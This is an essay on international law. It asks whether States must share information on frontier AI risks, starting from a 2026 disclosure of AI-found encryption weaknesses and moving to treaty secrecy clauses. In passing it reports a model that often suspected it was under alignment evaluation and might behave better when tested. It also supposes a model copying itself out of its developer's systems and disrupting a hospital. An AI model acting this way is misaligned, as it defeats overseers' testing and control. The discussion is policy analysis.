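Governments expect quantum computers to break RSA and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography, and have been preparing "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics. NIST, the US standards agency, already has post-quantum standards. The companies said that the new weaknesses do not affect these standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

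The known order of events is as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Who learned or disclosed what |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI find the weaknesses and "promptly" tell the US government |
| Unknown, but by 3 December | The United States tells Britain through classified channels; Cloudflare, an American internet company, also receives a briefing |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography |
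| 2 December | US agencies announce that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use; eight technology companies endorse the advice to switch |
| 3 December | Britain confirms the discovery; Germany advises a switch, citing published statements |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they made the discoveries; Canada publishes its own guidance |

The American announcement was confusing. In a joint statement with two other bodies, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The two messages are compatible, since a weakness that only a few governments could exploit would threaten military networks long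 before it threatened bank accounts. Many readers also confused the secret findings with the research Anthropic had published two days earlier.

Outside cryptographers read that published research and judged it no threat to cryptography in use, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), but they could not assess the secret findings. Soghoian, who writes on privacy and security, understood that those who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing further access if they spoke.

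### Which governments knew

Britain appears to be the only foreign government publicly confirmed to have received a briefing. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) quotes him in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* as saying, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer, and he said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

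Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". That is reassuring for bank customers, but less so for foreign ministries, which have to worry about other States' intelligence services.

The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Britain probably had early knowledge because it and the United States share signals intelligence, including the results of codebreaking, under a 1946 agreement that was kept secret for decades. That partnership has nothing to do with hazardous activities, and most countries have no equivalent.

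Germany took a different position, at least in public. On 3 December its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also called for a swift move to post-quantum methods, but cited recent publications by AI companies and American agencies as the reason. BSI president Claudia Plattner said that a final assessment of the actual risk was hardly possible (AFP, *BSI und US-Behörden raten zu besserer Verschlüsselung wegen KI-Fortschritts*, Unternehmen-Heute). The BSI warned that somebody might develop methods that endanger encryption, while the NCSC was confirming that somebody already had. This suggests that the BSI had not seen the findings, though it may have been told about them in confidence.

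It is less clear whether Canada was warned. Its signals intelligence agency works closely with the NSA and may well have received a briefing, but the title of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) refers only to future threats. There is no public sign that Washington told China, Russia or the many developing countries whose banks and ministries use the same cryptography.

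### What article 14 would have left owing

The International Law Commission's prevention articles probably would not cover this discovery, even if they were binding. They deal with harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, whereas broken encryption mainly exposes secrets and money. Article 14 is still a useful standard for comparison. Under it, even if the United States validly claimed secrecy, it would still owe other States a general description of the risk, the type and extent of possible harm, and as much other information as it could provide.

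The public learned much of that: that the weaknesses exist, that they affect systems in use, that officials see no immediate and widespread danger, and that the post-quantum standards do not share them. The last point is the most valuable, and more practical than anything Ecuador received from Colombia, because it offers a remedy. A government that replaces all its older public-key methods does not need to know which older method is weak.

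The description of the extent of harm was much less detailed. A government cannot replace all its systems at once, and even Britain's target for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. The names of the algorithms would help a government decide what to replace first and judge which of its old messages are at risk. New encryption does not protect messages that have already been intercepted, and adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt", according to an NSA press release quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026).

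The case for withholding the methods is strong. Withholding the names is harder to justify, though a name would tell a hostile laboratory with a capable model where to search. The secrecy was also incomplete, because the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from that list a possible non-quantum attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Soghoian reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier then heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than most people. In a post reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. According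 to a Bloomingbit article of December 2026, the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA.

A hostile intelligence service could follow these clues as easily as anyone, so the secrecy may have inconvenienced defenders more than attackers. Soghoian feared that frightened organisations would rush the switch and break important systems. Other experts thought people were reading too much into the advisories. A government that had not been briefed had to plan based on conflicting rumours about RSA.

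Article 14 would allow the United States to give different States different information, because it requires only what is possible "under the circumstances", and the circumstances include which State is asking. The United States could tell Germany the names in confidence and give Russia only the general warning. But its reason for treating them differently would have to be connected with the secret, and ordinary diplomatic annoyance with Germany would not be enough.

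### A secret that also protected its possible victims

Ecuador could not have harmed anyone by learning what was in Colombia's herbicide, but a State that learns how to break a cipher can read the messages of every other State that uses it. Each recipient of a full warning would have been both a possible victim and a possible attacker, so some secrecy served the affected States as well as the State of origin. A rule requiring the United States to send the methods to all 192 other UN members would have left most of them worse off.

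A foreign government may still doubt US motives. The NSA protects American networks and also breaks foreign codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that others do not know about. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. He offers no evidence that it did, but points out that the US process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the underlying mathematics. Because the companies withheld their discovery dates, other States also cannot tell how long Washington has had the findings. The public advice to switch systems weakens this suspicion somewhat, since the NSA could not use these weaknesses to read the systems that switch.

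Nobody involved has pointed to a legal duty to warn other States. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as saying that the companies had committed in the "White House Accord" to act responsibly. This appears to be the voluntary agreement of September. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Britain learned of the danger as an intelligence partner. A government may share warnings well as a favour, but the countries it leaves out have no rule to cite when they ask for the same.

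The warning also concerned a discovery made with AI, but said very little about the models used. The companies did not disclose how much human help or computing the models needed, or whether a model already on the market could repeat the result. Those facts would help a neighbouring State judge how soon criminals might be able to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI said that there are also AI laboratories outside the United States, and that they were strengthening safeguards to stop their own models from helping to develop such attacks. Both remarks suggest that the companies expect others to achieve the same result.

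### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have set up a channel for AI incidents that could carry warnings of this kind. Washington announced it, along with a bilateral dialogue on AI, after a summit in September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). No public text appears to define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or list what a report must contain. Without such a text there is no secrecy exception either, but neither government needs one if it has not promised to share anything in particular.

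A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows what a firmer promise could look like. It required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty was binding but narrow enough that neither side had to describe its weapons. An AI equivalent might cover a model that has escaped its developer's control and is operating on computers abroad. The notifying government could describe what the model was doing and how to block it without handing over the model's weights.

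A channel between governments also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that President Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. As Bessent described it, the agreement concerns how AI is used and gives neither side a right to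 information.

The encryption findings would have been a hard first case for the channel. China has the resources to exploit a weakness, and American officials would have expected it to try. They could still have used the channel to send China the outline they gave the public, which would have revealed nothing new.

### National AI institutes

Government institutes that test AI models share more technical detail, mostly between friendly governments. In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum under which their institutes would exchange staff and share information on models' capabilities and risks. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published a report. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco to form a wider network, which does not include China. Its members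 have since run joint tests, including on how well AI agents resist attempts to make them leak sensitive data.

This cooperation is voluntary. The memorandum is a statement of intent, and the network does not require an institute to warn the others when it finds something dangerous. The most important confidentiality terms are in each institute's agreements with companies, which are largely unpublished. An institute may therefore know that a model can help with a cyberattack and be unable to tell its counterpart in Tokyo unless the developer agrees. Institutes accept this restriction to get access, because a company would be reluctant to show an unreleased model to one government if nine others could ask for the results.

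The American institute's purpose also changed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it, among other things, to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It can still exchange test results, but a foreign regulator would be wise not to rely on it to report problems with an American model.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

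The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closest to a legal duty to warn other governments. Under article 25(2), the parties "shall, as appropriate," exchange relevant and useful information about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This expressly includes risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. The convention largely excludes research on systems not yet available for use, but that exclusion does not affect this duty, which may still cover an unreleased model.

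Under that wording, a party might well have to tell the others something about a discovery like the encryption weaknesses, since private communication is a human right and the finding came from private research. "As appropriate" gives the party wide discretion over what to send and when. Article 25 sets no deadline and has no separate exception for trade secrets, though a State would probably argue that sharing one is not appropriate.

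Article 3 removes most of what is left where security is involved. A party need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", provided that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention altogether. These are limits on the convention's scope, so a State that relies on them owes no summary or substitute. The national security clause is not self-judging, so other parties could dispute whether an activity relates to national security, but only by negotiation or through the conference of the parties, because the convention sets up no court.

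The limits cover activities, so research at a private company does not become a national security activity merely because the result interests the NSA. But once the government takes the finding into a classified process, it can argue that its own handling of the information is protected. A finding could therefore fall outside the convention shortly after a company reported it.

The convention binds only States that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The United States signed in 2024 under President Biden, but signing alone does not oblige it to exchange anything. China took no part in the negotiations.

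### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so even a weak text would cover States that the Council of Europe's convention does not.

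The compact is still a proposal, and States have yet to negotiate what they would have to disclose, to whom, and what they could withhold. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are political commitments, so the compact would probably not be legally binding unless the members made it a treaty. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. Britain would then be asking other governments to report incidents before its own law specifically required frontier developers to report them.

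The encryption findings tested the idea within three days. Britain confirmed the discovery, roughly as a duty to disclose risks would require, and then referred further questions to the NSA. Governments that receive classified information from an ally normally promise not to pass it on without the ally's consent. Unless the compact deals with such promises, a signatory could honestly say that it wants to warn its neighbours but is not free to.

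### What American security controls leave for others

In 2026, the United States is increasingly treating frontier models as security assets, which affects allies as well as rivals. The clearest example is the Commerce Department's June order against foreign access to two Anthropic models, which on its face made no exception for friendly governments. An ally that had been testing the models to protect its own networks would have lost access and then depended on the US government to tell it what the reported jailbreak could do.

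Britain, at least, has had access to Anthropic's models since then. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on its tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be undergoing an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Other governments need facts like this because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it will in use. The institute published the finding, so countries without access to the model could learn of it too.

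The June executive order on testing could slow warnings between governments. Trusted partners wait while the US government tests a model, so if a developer counted a foreign institute among them, the institute would start its own tests up to a month late. If measurements of a model's cyber abilities were classified, an ally could get them only through intelligence channels, and its intelligence service might be unable to share them with the civilian institute that tests models or with the bank regulator.

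Rivals have fewer ways to learn about AI dangers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. American officials who believe this will see a Chinese request to test a model, even one from a safety institute, as an attempt to copy it. China could read the published system cards and use whatever versions of the models its researchers can access. To learn a finding that neither reveals, such as the names of the weak algorithms, it would have to rely on its spies, its own models, or the kind of inference Valsorda drew from the NSA's advice.

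## Whether the exceptions would swallow a duty to disclose frontier AI information

A secrecy exception matters only if a State has a duty to share the information. Probably no State currently has to notify its neighbours of a frontier AI training run, because the prevention articles and the Espoo Convention were drafted with factories, dams and reactors in mind.

### Whether the existing rules cover AI

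The prevention articles apply to activities that risk significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". Under the International Law Commission's strict definition of this phrase, the activity must itself have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality "in response to a natural law", without "an intervening policy decision".

Whether AI development passes this test depends on how the harm comes about. If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, or a foreign intelligence service steals the weights and uses them to attack a power grid, a human decision comes between the training and the harm. This is close to the Commission's example of stockpiled weapons, whose use in war falls outside the articles, although a terrorist's choice is not exactly a policy decision.

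Loss of control fits the articles better. If a model copied itself out of its developer's computers and shut down a hospital abroad without instruction, the event would resemble the accidental explosion of a stockpile, which the articles do cover. One could object that gas drifts by itself, whereas software spreads because people connected the computers and left them open. This objection is rather formalistic if patients have died, but it follows the commentary closely. *Transboundary harm*, a page from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), notes that some writers would extend the rules on cross-border harm to the cyber realm, but the requirement of physical consequences is an obstacle for them too.

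Other parts of the commentary favour coverage. The Commission left the articles open to new technologies by not listing activities. It also accepted that new knowledge can bring an activity already under way within the articles, for example when science reveals a hidden weakness in a structure. A similar case would be a developer discovering halfway through training that a model has a dangerous ability.

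A duty to disclose is easier to apply to a data centre than to a model. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* draws on 247 AI projects announced between 2018 and 2025 to study their carbon and water effects under the law on cross-border harm. These effects are physical, but disclosing them would produce figures on electricity and cooling water, and nothing about what the model can do. The Espoo Convention lists large thermal power stations, so a State that builds one for a data centre near its border may have to notify its neighbour of the emissions. Training a model is not on the list, and the United States and China are not parties to the convention.

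### Arguments for a wider duty

Scholars who think States are responsible for AI tend to rely on broader principles. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that States must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, which calls for action before the evidence is conclusive. In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

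The argument avoids the problem of physical consequences, although lawyers still dispute how far the precautionary principle binds States. It also leads to a duty to regulate, which a State could fulfil without informing its neighbours. Regulation would help them indirectly, since a government that regulates AI has to collect information that it could then share.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* comes closer to a duty owed to other States, arguing that international law "arguably" obliges a State to take care when it allows companies to develop AI agents on its territory, whether the danger is malfunction or misuse. Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, examine similar duties when States use AI themselves, and Truby, in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, relies on due diligence to justify joint action before a crisis. But as Just Security acknowledges,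 States are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm. A government that has seen alarming test results would struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable, so a government that wants to avoid responsibility has a reason not to ask for tests.

Governments have not agreed that due diligence binds them in this way outside environmental law. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a 2015 norm that States should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The norm is voluntary, though some States consider due diligence binding in cyberspace. The norm does not require a State to monitor everything on its networks, and it fits training runs poorly because training a model is not in itself a wrongful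 act.

The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025. Penelope Ridings, who leads the work, has asked whether the International Court of Justice made it possible to recognise a general duty not to harm other States, according to the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026), another member, recalled that several governments had argued in the climate case for a duty that extends beyond environmental harm. He suggested treating the duty not to cause harm as the general foundation and the duty of prevention, which includes impact assessments, as its environmental version. On that view, a State hosting an AI developer would have to take reasonable care but would not automatically have to assess impacts or notify anyone.

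Probably, customary international law supports a duty to give an emergency warning about a known and serious AI danger, but gives little support to a duty of routine notice before training. The secrecy clauses would therefore matter most if a future treaty required routine notice and copied those clauses.

### One training run, item by item

Suppose such a treaty requires notice of any training run above 10^26 computing operations. A company in State A plans a run of 10^27 operations over four months in a commercial data centre, and State A's government expects to use the finished model for cyber defence. State A has to notify State B.

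No court has applied either clause to a training run, so the table below is analysis. It assumes that A's law protects trade secrets and classified information in the usual way, and that a treaty using Espoo's wording would also keep Espoo's minimum requirements for what an assessment must contain. A can send only information that exists, which before training starts means forecasts and results from earlier models. A would send the rest during the run.

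| Information | Plausible secrecy claim | Still owed under article 14 | Still owed under Espoo's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and date | Weak for a commercial run; strong on security grounds for a secret military one | The warning, with an approximate date | The warning, unless the run's existence is protected |
| Computing used | Arguable industrial secret; rarely vital to security | A range | Perhaps only that the run exceeds the threshold |
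| Location | Weak for a commercial site; strong for a military one | The site, or at least the region and who controls it | The site if commercial; perhaps nothing if military |
| Architecture and methods | Strong industrial secret | Features that affect the risk, such as an ability to act unsupervised | A basic description of the activity |
| Training data | Strong for the exact selection; security claim for classified data | Broad categories, including any data on pathogens | Broad categories, unless national law protects them |
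| Weights | Very strong on both grounds | No weights, but a description of the danger if someone stole them | No weights and no express duty to offer a substitute |
| Dangerous-capability results | Arguable industrial secret; security claim for cyber and weapons results | What harm the model could cause or assist, and how severe | The likely impact, minus protected results |
| Details of hazardous tests | Strong security claim for weapons tests; industrial secret for new methods | The kind of test, the number of attempts and the limitations | Methods and assumptions, minus protected parts |
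| Safeguards and known failures | Industrial secret for designs; security claim for unrepaired failures | What the safeguards cover and what a failure allows | Measures to reduce the impact, minus protected parts |
| Security against theft | Strong security claim for details | The kind of attacker the defences should stop | Perhaps nothing |
| Emergency contact | None | Everything | Everything |
| Later incidents | Partial, mainly for the technical cause | A prompt warning, the effects and how to block them; article 14 may not reach emergencies | A warning if follow-up study reveals a danger, minus protected details |

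B has little need for the model's architecture or weights, which have the strongest claims to secrecy. It could not use the architecture to protect its hospitals, and the weights would simply give it a copy of the product. B does need the capability results, known failures and incidents, and A can usually warn B about these without revealing what is secret.

The computing figure shows how the two clauses differ. A competitor could use the exact number to help estimate the run's cost and the model's size. A range such as 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 would disclose much less, and B could still see roughly how the run compares with earlier ones. Article 14 would probably require A to give the range. Under Espoo's wording, A could omit the figure and offer nothing in its place, although B would know from the notice that the run exceeds 10^26.

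The location of an AI data centre is often hard to keep secret. Persuasion, an opinion newsletter, reports that the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. However, it also says that powerful systems may within a few years need so little hardware that nobody could find them this way.

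### How the exceptions could swallow the duty

A determined government could still tell B very little, because industrial secrecy or national security offers some basis for withholding every item in the table except the emergency contact. Companies already disclose little where no law compels them. *Governance & Regulation* reports that the 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 leading agent systems and found that most developers shared little about safety and evaluations. If Hattingh is right that the mere existence of a capability can be a trade secret, a company could object even to a one-line summary of its test results.

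The security ground is also easier to invoke for AI than for a solvent factory. The factory's secret recipe was separate from the dangerous leak. With AI, the ability that makes a model dangerous to B, such as finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid, is also what A's cyber command wants to keep to itself, so A could honestly call it vital to its national security.

A might claim that the very existence of a military training run is secret and send no notice. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) addresses the same objection in proposing that States give notice of offensive AI operations that could harm civilians. To protect secrecy, the notice would only have to confirm that an internal review took place and give its conclusion on proportionality. But the duty begins only when the government itself determines that the operation has reached a certain level,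 so a government can avoid the duty by declining to make that determination. The paper concedes that this weakness "cannot be closed from inside the notification requirement". A duty to notify other States of risky training runs would have the same weakness if A decided which runs were risky.

Critics of the secrecy clause warned in 1993 that it might let the State of origin decide whether to transmit any information. They would have another argument in the case of AI, because other States cannot detect a training run by sampling the air, as they can with some pollution. If another State did complain, and a court had jurisdiction, the court might review only whether the State of origin had acted in good faith.

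This case is convincing against Espoo's wording, which sets a low threshold for harm and doesn't expressly preserve any duty once a State invokes the exception. The case against article 14 depends mostly on A behaving badly with no one able to stop it. That fear is realistic, but a lack of enforcement would also weaken a disclosure duty with no exceptions.

### What a description of the risk would tell another State

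Article 14 would still entitle State B to a description of the risk and the type and extent of possible harm. State A could usually write one without revealing how the model works. It might report that, with the safeguards off, the model helped biology graduates through most of the steps for growing a known pathogen but could not help them design a new one. It might also report that the safeguards blocked nearly all of several thousand hostile requests, and that a stolen copy could run without them.

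With those few sentences, B could tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, stock the right treatments, and press A about theft. The encryption warning of December 2026 similarly identified for governments which standards were safe, without explaining the attack.

The description is less useful if A reports that there is nothing to worry about. Colombia assured Ecuador that its herbicide was about as toxic as baby shampoo, and Ecuador could not check. If A writes that the model failed to carry out a dangerous cyberattack in testing, B needs to know how many times the testers tried. If each attempt is independent and has a chance *p* of success, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A could truthfully report that the model failed every test after either 20 or 200 attempts, but at the usual 95% confidence level, 20 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to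 about 14%, while 200 failures lower that limit to about 1.5%.

Even 200 failures mean little if the testers gave the model poor tools, left its safeguards on, or tested a model that recognised the test and held back. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5.2 often suspected it was in an alignment evaluation, so B should ask about the last possibility. B would also want to know how well people performed the same task without the model. A could supply all of this without disclosing the weights or the training code, so "as much information as possible" should include it. Espoo requires an account of predictive methods and "underlying assumptions", which also favours disclosure, but only as far as A's secrecy laws allow.

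The extent of the harm is harder to describe. An engineer can calculate how far chlorine will travel from a broken tank, but there is no accepted method for estimating casualties abroad from an AI model's test score. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that neither the nature of AI risks nor their probability is fully known. To be honest in its notice, A might therefore have to say that it does not know how bad an accident could be. That is useful to B, though A should have to explain what it tried to find out.

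With these details, B could prepare for the dangers A had admitted and recognise a superficial assessment. But B could not tell whether A had invented the figures or tested a weaker model than the one it meant to release. To find out, B would need somebody inside the laboratory, or technical verification that both governments trusted. A description can therefore support a warning system between States that broadly trust each other, but is a weak basis for such a system between the United States and China.

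### Information that is dangerous to publish

Some information should stay secret because almost anyone could use it to do harm. A test record might contain working instructions for making a pathogen, or prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Neither article 14 nor the Espoo Convention names this risk as a ground for withholding information.

State A could try to justify withholding the dangerous detail on national security grounds, since a pathogen released in State B might well reach A. That argument would be fair for many weapons-related findings, but weaker for a jailbreak that mainly helps criminals defraud people in other countries, because article 14 protects only the security of the State of origin. Industrial secrecy would apply only if the detail also happened to be commercially valuable. Without a suitable ground for withholding such details, governments would probably stretch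 "national security" to cover everything alarming, and could then use the broader meaning to withhold information that is merely embarrassing.

A treaty could instead make the danger of misuse a separate ground for withholding information, as California does with "public safety". This ground should allow a State to withhold the instructions but not the warning. A would have to tell B that a jailbreak exists, what it makes the model do and whether a fix is coming, but could withhold the wording. If the developer can fix the flaw, the right to withhold could end once users have had time to install the fix.

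This division does not always work. Once other laboratories know that a model has found a new route to a weapon, a capable team may need little more to find it. In that case A might warn only a few named officials in B, who would promise not to circulate the finding. Those officials could still misuse it. If A withholds the warning for that reason, it should have to explain why it distrusts them with this particular danger. Otherwise it could exclude any government it disliked.

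The clause would also have to distinguish disclosure to governments from disclosure to the public. A method that a government should not publish may be safe to share with a public health agency that needs it to prepare a treatment. Article 14 applies one test to both, and only the words "under the circumstances" account for the difference.

### Drafting a narrower exception

The easiest improvement would be to specify what every notice must contain. The minimum could be the date, a range for the computing power used, the kinds of serious harm the developer tested for, the general results, the limits of the tests, and a contact available at any hour. A State could then withhold details from an item but could not leave it blank. B would still receive most of what it needs for its own preparations. A would give up little by disclosing this information about a commercial run, because most of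 it resembles what developers already publish or report in California. Governments would resist more strongly for military runs, and might demand that the treaty exclude them.

For incidents, the minimum must also specify when the duty begins. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found that the EU and California mostly require harm before a developer has to report. Under California's SB 53, for instance, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may detect the theft but never learn what the thief did with the model. Under such rules, the developer has no duty to report the theft, so it does not need to claim secrecy.

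The World Health Organization's regulations offer a better model, because they require States to report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* would allow escalation before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single actor can see both the danger and its results. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests a definition of reportable incidents that includes stolen model weights, failed biological safeguards and a significant loss of control, with about 72 hours to report. That is reasonable for a report on causes but much too long for a first warning about a model that is already spreading.

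States would also need a channel for sending the notice. Just Security, discussing sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok, found no diplomatic channel for a rapid joint response to AI harms in general. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a 24-hour network, but only its parties can use it, and only for certain police work. A list of telephone numbers would meet little political resistance, which is a good reason to agree on one early.

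A closed list of protected items would go further. The treaty might let States withhold only weights, source code, the exact training data, the design of security systems and instructions for causing harm. A company could no longer keep a test result secret by calling it valuable. But AI changes quickly, and a list could soon be out of date. The International Law Commission avoided listing hazardous activities for the same reason. Governments will also not readily give up protection for secrets they cannot yet foresee. They might accept a list that a committee of the parties could amend every year or two, though the committee would come under pressure to lengthen it.

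An override rule could bar States from citing industrial secrecy to withhold the most useful facts: a model's ability to cause severe harm, a known failure of its safeguards, or an incident. European law has a similar rule for information on emissions. The drafters would have to define these facts narrowly, because almost everything about a model relates in some way to its abilities. Developers would object less if the rule required disclosure only to governments that had promised confidentiality. Few military powers would sign if the override also applied to national security, so a workable version would probably leave that exception in place.

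Requiring written reasons is less ambitious, and article 14 should have done so from the start. A would identify each omission, name the ground it relied on, and explain why a summary or a range would not protect the secret. This would expose careless claims and give a court something to review. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points to Canadian practice, which pairs an exclusion with a duty to justify using it. The requirement would make States only slightly less willing to consent, although an honest explanation can reveal part of the secret. It also would not help if A never mentioned a run at all.

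To address that problem, the treaty would need a trigger that A does not control. A fixed computing threshold is better than A's own finding of risk, even though computing power only roughly predicts how dangerous a model will be. The duty should begin when A authorises the run, the stage that *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* also prefers. A could not easily plead ignorance, because companies that rent out computing power can identify their customers and keep records (Luo, 2026). Luo proposes that States meet any duty of due diligence by regulating these companies, without placing the international duty on them. A laboratory that owns its data centre would need a separate reporting rule.

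An independent reviewer would do the most to stop false claims. One or more cleared experts, acceptable to both States, could read the withheld material and tell B whether the secrecy was justified and whether A had described the risk fairly. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* cites closed court hearings as evidence that States already tolerate similar arrangements. That claim is optimistic about the International Court of Justice, which has seldom obtained documents that a State wanted to hide. The OPCW's inspectors are a more encouraging precedent, though nobody has tested their right to inspect a military site over a government's objection.

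An existing regulator could be the reviewer. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which evaluators and regulators in different countries give one another assurances about safety. A's regulator would read the secrets, and B would rely on that regulator's assurance while keeping the power to act in an emergency. A gives up much less secrecy this way, since no foreigner sees the file, but the arrangement helps B only if A's regulator is independent of A's government and its AI industry.

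States' consent to a reviewer would depend as much on its powers as on its membership. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty described in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, would pause AI development once AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. States would need to trust a reviewer that can trigger a pause far more than one that can only tell B that A has left out too much. Governments might accept the weaker reviewer for commercial training runs but refuse it for military ones, which would at least protect B from A's industrial secrecy claims.

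States will want something in return for disclosing information. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that middle powers could attach conditions to market access. Similar pressure has worked before, since American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly to protect their exports. It would have some effect on developers that want to sell in Europe, India or Japan, but much less on a government that has built a model for its own armed forces and does not intend to sell it.
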